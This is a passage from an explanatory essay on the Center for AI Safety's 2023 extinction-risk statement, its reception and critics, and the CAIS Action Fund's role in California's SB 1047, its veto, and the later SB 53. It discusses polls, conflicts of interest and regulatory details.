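When CAIS launched the statement, the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed the hope of bringing extinction risk "further into" the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme. By December, CAIS was saying that the statement had placed the risk "firmly within" that window.

The subject became easier to raise in 2023. In March, a reporter read Jean-Pierre a warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless AI development stopped, and she and others in the briefing room laughed, The Independent reported. The *New York Times* later put CAIS's statement on its front page, and the BBC, Reuters and many other outlets covered it. By the autumn, the heads of two major governing bodies had quoted it in prepared speeches.

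It is unclear how much of the change CAIS caused, because much else happened in those months. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and had millions of users by the spring. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March, and the pause letter followed about a week later. Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI recalled in *AGI Safety* that he had sensed some hesitation about advanced AI at a researchers' workshop that February, and that GPT-4 then surprised him and, he thought, many others in the field.

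The week before the statement appeared, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic for talks that included existential threats, according to the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023). His government had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. CAIS later advised that taskforce on the science program of the UK's AI summit, and Krueger joined the founding team of the institute Sunak announced. Those contacts may have influenced British policy more than the statement did, though the statement may have helped make them possible.

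Polls do not settle the question either. CAIS's press release cited a poll, taken before the statement, in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, but that question covers every kind of worry, and the period includes the rise of ChatGPT. When YouGov asked specifically about AI ending the human race, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned in April 2023 and 43% in mid-2025. If the statement raised public fear of extinction, the rise did not last. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but the wording differs from YouGov's, so the two figures do not measure a trend.

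Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers before and after the statement, in 2022 and in the autumn of 2023. Both times, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This fits Hendrycks's account that the statement brought an existing worry into the open, and there is no sign in these results that it changed researchers' minds.

Being free to discuss a risk is also far from treating it as a global priority. In *When AI goes rogue* (2026), reprinted in The Star, a *New York Times* writer described meeting Nate Soares, co-author of a book on extinction from AI, in May 2026. Soares was baffled that more journalists were not covering the threat. The writer did not cover it afterwards either, because other issues "seemed more pressing". By September, the mainstream outlet Axios was explaining the scenarios to general readers in *Here's how AI could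 kill us all* (2026).

### The critics

Many critics thought the statement drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies such harms, objected to the focus on AI acting by itself, particularly from people who had put billions of dollars into AI companies. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that runaway AI was probably still some way off, so more urgent risks, including the power of those who control AI, should get more weight. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent ones.

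Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested part of this criticism in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and UK. Participants who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. The results are good evidence about the public's concerns, but they don't show whether discussing existential risk diverts limited research grants and legislators' time from immediate harms.

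Others suspected the companies' motives. Matteo Wong, in *The Atlantic*, called AI doomerism "a decoy". A *Telegraph* column, quoted in the discussion under *Statement on AI Extinction*, argued that large firms welcome heavy regulation because they can afford to comply and new competitors cannot. Altman had told the US Senate two weeks before the statement that he supported government licenses for makers of the most advanced models. The usual reply was that most signatories were academics, who had no such interest.

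That reply defends the academics' sincerity but leaves the companies' motives open, since a professor can believe in a risk that is also useful to OpenAI. Some of the professors also held posts at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. One commenter added that academics had something to gain too, because they could sign a sentence about extinction without changing anything about their own work. But OpenAI seems to have wanted a particular kind of regulation rather than simply more of it, since Altman threatened that same month to leave Europe over the AI Act, before softening his position.

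A list of names is also a weak argument. Roose noted that researchers who predict disruption on this scale "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". Readers cannot tell how many people CAIS asked or how many refused, and LeCun's absence shows that equally distinguished experts disagreed. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that even careful expert estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events and no accepted theory to base them on. CAIS can answer that the *Overview* gives reasons, and that governments prepare for other unprecedented dangers without a reliable probability. The signatures are still some evidence that the concern deserves a hearing, since several signatories were warning about their own products, but they show little about how large the risk is.

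### What the signatories did next

The heads of the AI companies have continued to warn about AI's risks while developing it. Amodei said in September 2025 that advanced AI carried a 25% chance of catastrophic consequences, among which he included severe job losses and misuse as well as loss of control. A year later Altman said that managing the risks ahead "could go very wrong". Both remarks appear in The Washington Times (2026). Ilya Sutskever, who signed the statement as OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 to found a company whose stated aim is safe superintelligence.

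Krueger now thinks the warning failed. He founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and he wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development. Krueger (2026) writes in *Rogue AI is already here* that Anthropic had recently abandoned a commitment not to release systems that might cause catastrophic harm, and that the company justified this by arguing that its competitors were racing ahead. If so, Anthropic was responding to the competitive pressure that CAIS had described in 2023 as a source of risk.

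Other signatories have pressed governments to act. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, urged governments at a summit in India in February 2026 to restrain AI companies. Analysts expected US spending on AI to exceed $600 billion that year, according to Fortune's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026). In *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu), Lieu called for mandatory standards for the most advanced models. He cited a new statement by more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies. Unlike the 2023 statement, it made a specific request of government, asking for federal help in building the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

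## The Action Fund and California's SB 1047

CAIS's 2023 statement asked for no particular law. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was campaigning for one.

US tax law has two tests for how much a charity may lobby. Under the clearer one, a charity with CAIS's 2023 expenses could have spent roughly $557,000 on lobbying that year. A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby without limit for its social purpose, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast that policymakers had been contacting CAIS, which wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work" (quoted in Gorrell 2024, Pirate Wires). One of those policymakers was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco.

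The Action Fund was formed in July 2023, according to its tax return for that year, which Intellispect reproduces in part. Its federal lobbying registration took effect on 11 September, and by December it had two employees, with Hendrycks as its unpaid president. It raised $718,870 in 2023 and spent $139,139. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) could have covered that spending within its own lobbying limit. In its 2024 year in review, CAIS wrote that it had launched the Action Fund that year, probably referring to the public launch, a July 2024 event in Washington with speeches by a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman.

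In Washington, the Action Fund worked mainly on funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. CAIS says the Action Fund organized and co-led a letter from more than 80 technology organizations asking Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work. It also says the Action Fund helped win $10 million for the institute by organizing a separate bipartisan letter from members of Congress. Congress did provide up to $10 million for the institute in March 2024, but no outside source confirms that the letter made a difference.

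### What the bill required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and an outside group that proposes it or organizes support is a sponsor. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Action Fund, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to any version of such a model that someone had fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

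Developers had to guard against "critical harms", which the bill defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting with little human oversight; and comparably grave harms. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

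- **Before training**, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and publish a safety and security protocol, with sensitive parts removed.
- **Before release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
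- **Every year**, it had to hire an independent auditor, starting in 2026, and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance. It also had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

The bill protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

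The attorney general could sue developers for violations, seeking damages, court orders and fines. Fines applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million.

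### How it changed

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments between March and August. The early version below comes from *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

| | March 2024 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
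| Developer's main test | Whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, certified under penalty of perjury | Whether it took reasonable care, with a signed statement of compliance |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency and a nine-member board |
| Independent audits | Optional | Yearly from 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the state | Published with redactions |
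| Basis for fines | Cost of developing the model, excluding labor | Cost of computing, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Prices | Developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform prices | No requirement |

Most of these changes made the bill easier on developers, but the rules on audits and publication became stricter. The change in the main test mattered most, because a developer can show that it acted carefully even when it cannot rule out that a model is dangerous.

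### What the Action Fund did

Gorrell said that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Goldman (2024) wrote in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks played a big role in drafting it. Calvin described the Action Fund's part as "technical advising" and said Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. These accounts are compatible, since the Action Fund could have supplied much of the text while Wiener decided what to keep.

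The Action Fund also campaigned for the bill by paying for a web page that urged visitors to contact their legislators. Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July. The trade group Chamber of Progress called the threats the bill addressed imaginary, and the Senate committee's staff answered by quoting CAIS's 2023 statement.

CAIS's year in review lists more than 70 academics, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies and several large unions among the bill's supporters. It also mentions over 4,000 calls to the governor's office and over 7,000 signatures on a petition. In their joint response to the veto, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024) said that another group, Accountable Tech, had sponsored the petition. The bill had three sponsors and many allies, so it is hard to say how much of the support came from the Action Fund's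 work.

### The objections

The most contentious issue was open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Investors including Andreessen Horowitz argued that companies would stop publishing models if they might be liable for what others did with them, according to Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024). In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's Rob Sherman told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

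The sponsors pointed to the August amendments. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin wrote that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties under the bill, and that the original developer was responsible for harm from a modified model only if the original model had caused or materially enabled it. The duty to be able to shut a model down covered only copies the developer still controlled.

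These changes reduced the problem but did not remove it. A developer still had to take reasonable care that outsiders could not use its published model to cause mass harm, and in 2024 nobody had a dependable way to prevent that. CAIS researchers were still working on safeguards that would survive tampering. If tests had shown a model to be dangerous, the bill could well have kept the developer from publishing it. Supporters saw this as the purpose of the bill, while critics thought open models were worth more than the protection.

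The direct effect on startups would have been small, because few would spend $100 million on training a single model. A model also had to pass both thresholds, so falling computing prices would have freed some models from the law instead of bringing smaller companies under it. The indirect effect is harder to dismiss, because many startups build on free models from companies such as Meta and would be worse off if those companies released fewer of them.

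On liability, the industry group TechNet said developers could not easily foresee how people might misuse their models. Calvin replied that "reasonable care" is the most common standard in existing injury law, and that the amended bill created no new criminal liability. Courts would still have had to decide what counts as reasonable for a technology with few agreed safety standards. The Senate committee's staff had warned in April that the bill used "reasonable" so often that it might be hard to interpret.

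Some critics misread the bill. As the committee's staff pointed out, it allowed a developer that could not rule out hazards to train a model if it took precautions. A coalition of industry associations had said that developers could not train a model until they had shown it was safe, which they could not do without training it.

Business groups also wanted the federal government to set the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Wiener told Semafor that much of that work rested on an executive order by President Biden, which any later president could change. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

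### The 77% figure

CAIS's year in review includes "77% of California voters" in the coalition behind SB 1047. The number comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), a poll of 800 likely voters in May. The firm did not name its client. Economic Security Project Action, the national group behind one of the bill's sponsors, later cited the result in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), but that does not show who paid for the California poll.

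The question described a proposal that would make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards, and the attorney general could hold it accountable if it did not. The question mentioned no costs or opposing arguments, and the poll came before the summer's amendments.

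The opponents' own poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), found 46% against the bill and 28% for it. Respondents first read that the bill would create a new state agency, could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and might drive jobs out of California. The claim about startups was misleading, given the cost of training a covered model. *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (Lovely, 2024) reported that the California Chamber of Commerce initially promoted the result without publishing the full poll.

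The fairest poll on SB 1047 used a question that gave both sides' arguments. Daniel Colson, who heads the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, agreed on the question with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the result.

| Dates in 2024 | Who was behind the poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
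|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Client not named | A favorable description | 77% | Not given |
| 9–12 August | Promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | Opponents' arguments | 28% | 46% |
| 11–13 September (national) | Paid for by a sponsor's national group | A description close to the May one | 80% | Not given |
| 13–14 September | A pro-regulation think tank and a critic of the bill | Both sides' arguments | 62% | 25% |

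AIPI's polls found similar support, at 59% in July (AIPI's *New Poll*) and 65% in August (AIPI's *Poll*). Most California voters therefore probably favored the bill once they heard a description of it, but about 60% is a better estimate of support than 77%. Many may never have heard of the bill before the interview.

### Hendrycks's outside interests

Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks had co-founded, announced its public launch in mid-July 2024. It sold tools for testing and securing AI models, and critics said he could profit from a bill that required safety testing and independent audits. He had testified for the bill two weeks earlier, while the company was still operating in secret.

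Hendrycks answered that the audits would only check whether companies had followed their own protocols, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Gorrell replied that developers might still buy Gray Swan's tools for the testing their protocols required. That was a fair point, because a company can gain from a larger market for testing without being the auditor.

On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid advisor. The company said that it took no position on SB 1047 and that its business did not depend on the bill. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million, though that figure is hard to check because the company was new and private. Hendrycks gave up the stake before the legislature's final votes, but he had held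 it while helping to shape the bill and gave it up only after critics had complained.

Hendrycks's role at Musk's xAI raised a different concern, since it tied a leading backer of the bill to a company it would regulate. He told TIME that he had accepted only token pay there to avoid conflicts of interest. Token pay would not rule out the influence of personal loyalty or access to Musk, who endorsed the bill. But xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover, so its commercial interest gave Hendrycks little reason to favor the bill, unless he expected the rules to hurt xAI's rivals more.

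### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15 on 28 August, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published that day by Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate approved the final text by 29 to 9 the next day, according to the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

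The signatories of CAIS's 2023 statement and their companies disagreed about the bill. Hinton and Bengio backed it, and Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the statement, said after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, whose chief executive had also signed, opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto letter, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and might need to act without Congress. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also said it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence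 about what AI systems could do.

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not offered this input while there was time to make changes. He had a point, because a concern about small models is a reason to pass a broader law rather than none.

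The argument for regulating uses of AI is strong when the harm depends on the setting, as when an employer uses AI to screen job applicants. It is weaker for weapons, because someone who wants to build one will not obey rules about how to use a model. That makes the developer the obvious party to regulate.

Newsom's doubts about the size threshold look better in hindsight. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivaled leading models on many tests. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's base model had cost about $6 million. The state agency could not have extended SB 1047 to such a model, because it had no power to lower the $100 million threshold. R1's test results and low cost do not, however, show that it could cause a critical harm.

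The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill had passed the Senate by that margin in its final vote, but in the Assembly it had fallen five votes short of the 54 needed. The legislature did not attempt an override.

### SB 53

Newsom set up a group of experts to advise on AI rules, and Wiener drew on its work for a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener's office promoted it as building on the AI companies' voluntary commitments. Wiener had said much the same about SB 1047, but the description fits the new bill better, because SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do about safety.

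SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and drops the one for training costs. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute.

SB 53 omits SB 1047's stronger controls. It does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it does not require a shutdown capability or independent audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut it from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis, which also lists Anthropic as a supporter.

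Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, together with a new group, the Secure AI Project. The Action Fund was not a sponsor, but people from CAIS and the Action Fund helped pass the law through other organizations. Two former CAIS staff members, Nicholas Beckstead and Thomas Woodside, were among the founders of the Secure AI Project. Beckstead had earlier run the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking arm of the failed exchange, and Woodside had co-written CAIS's 2023 overview of catastrophic risks. Calvin, by then at Encode, also worked on SB 53.

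SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but federal action could still undo it. In December 2025, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked on a bill that campaigners feared would override state rules. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, led more than 40 organizations in urging Trahan to reject any deal that included state AI laws. In its poll of Obernolte's district, 56% opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, though this poll too came from one side of the dispute. As of early June, Congress had not passed the bill.
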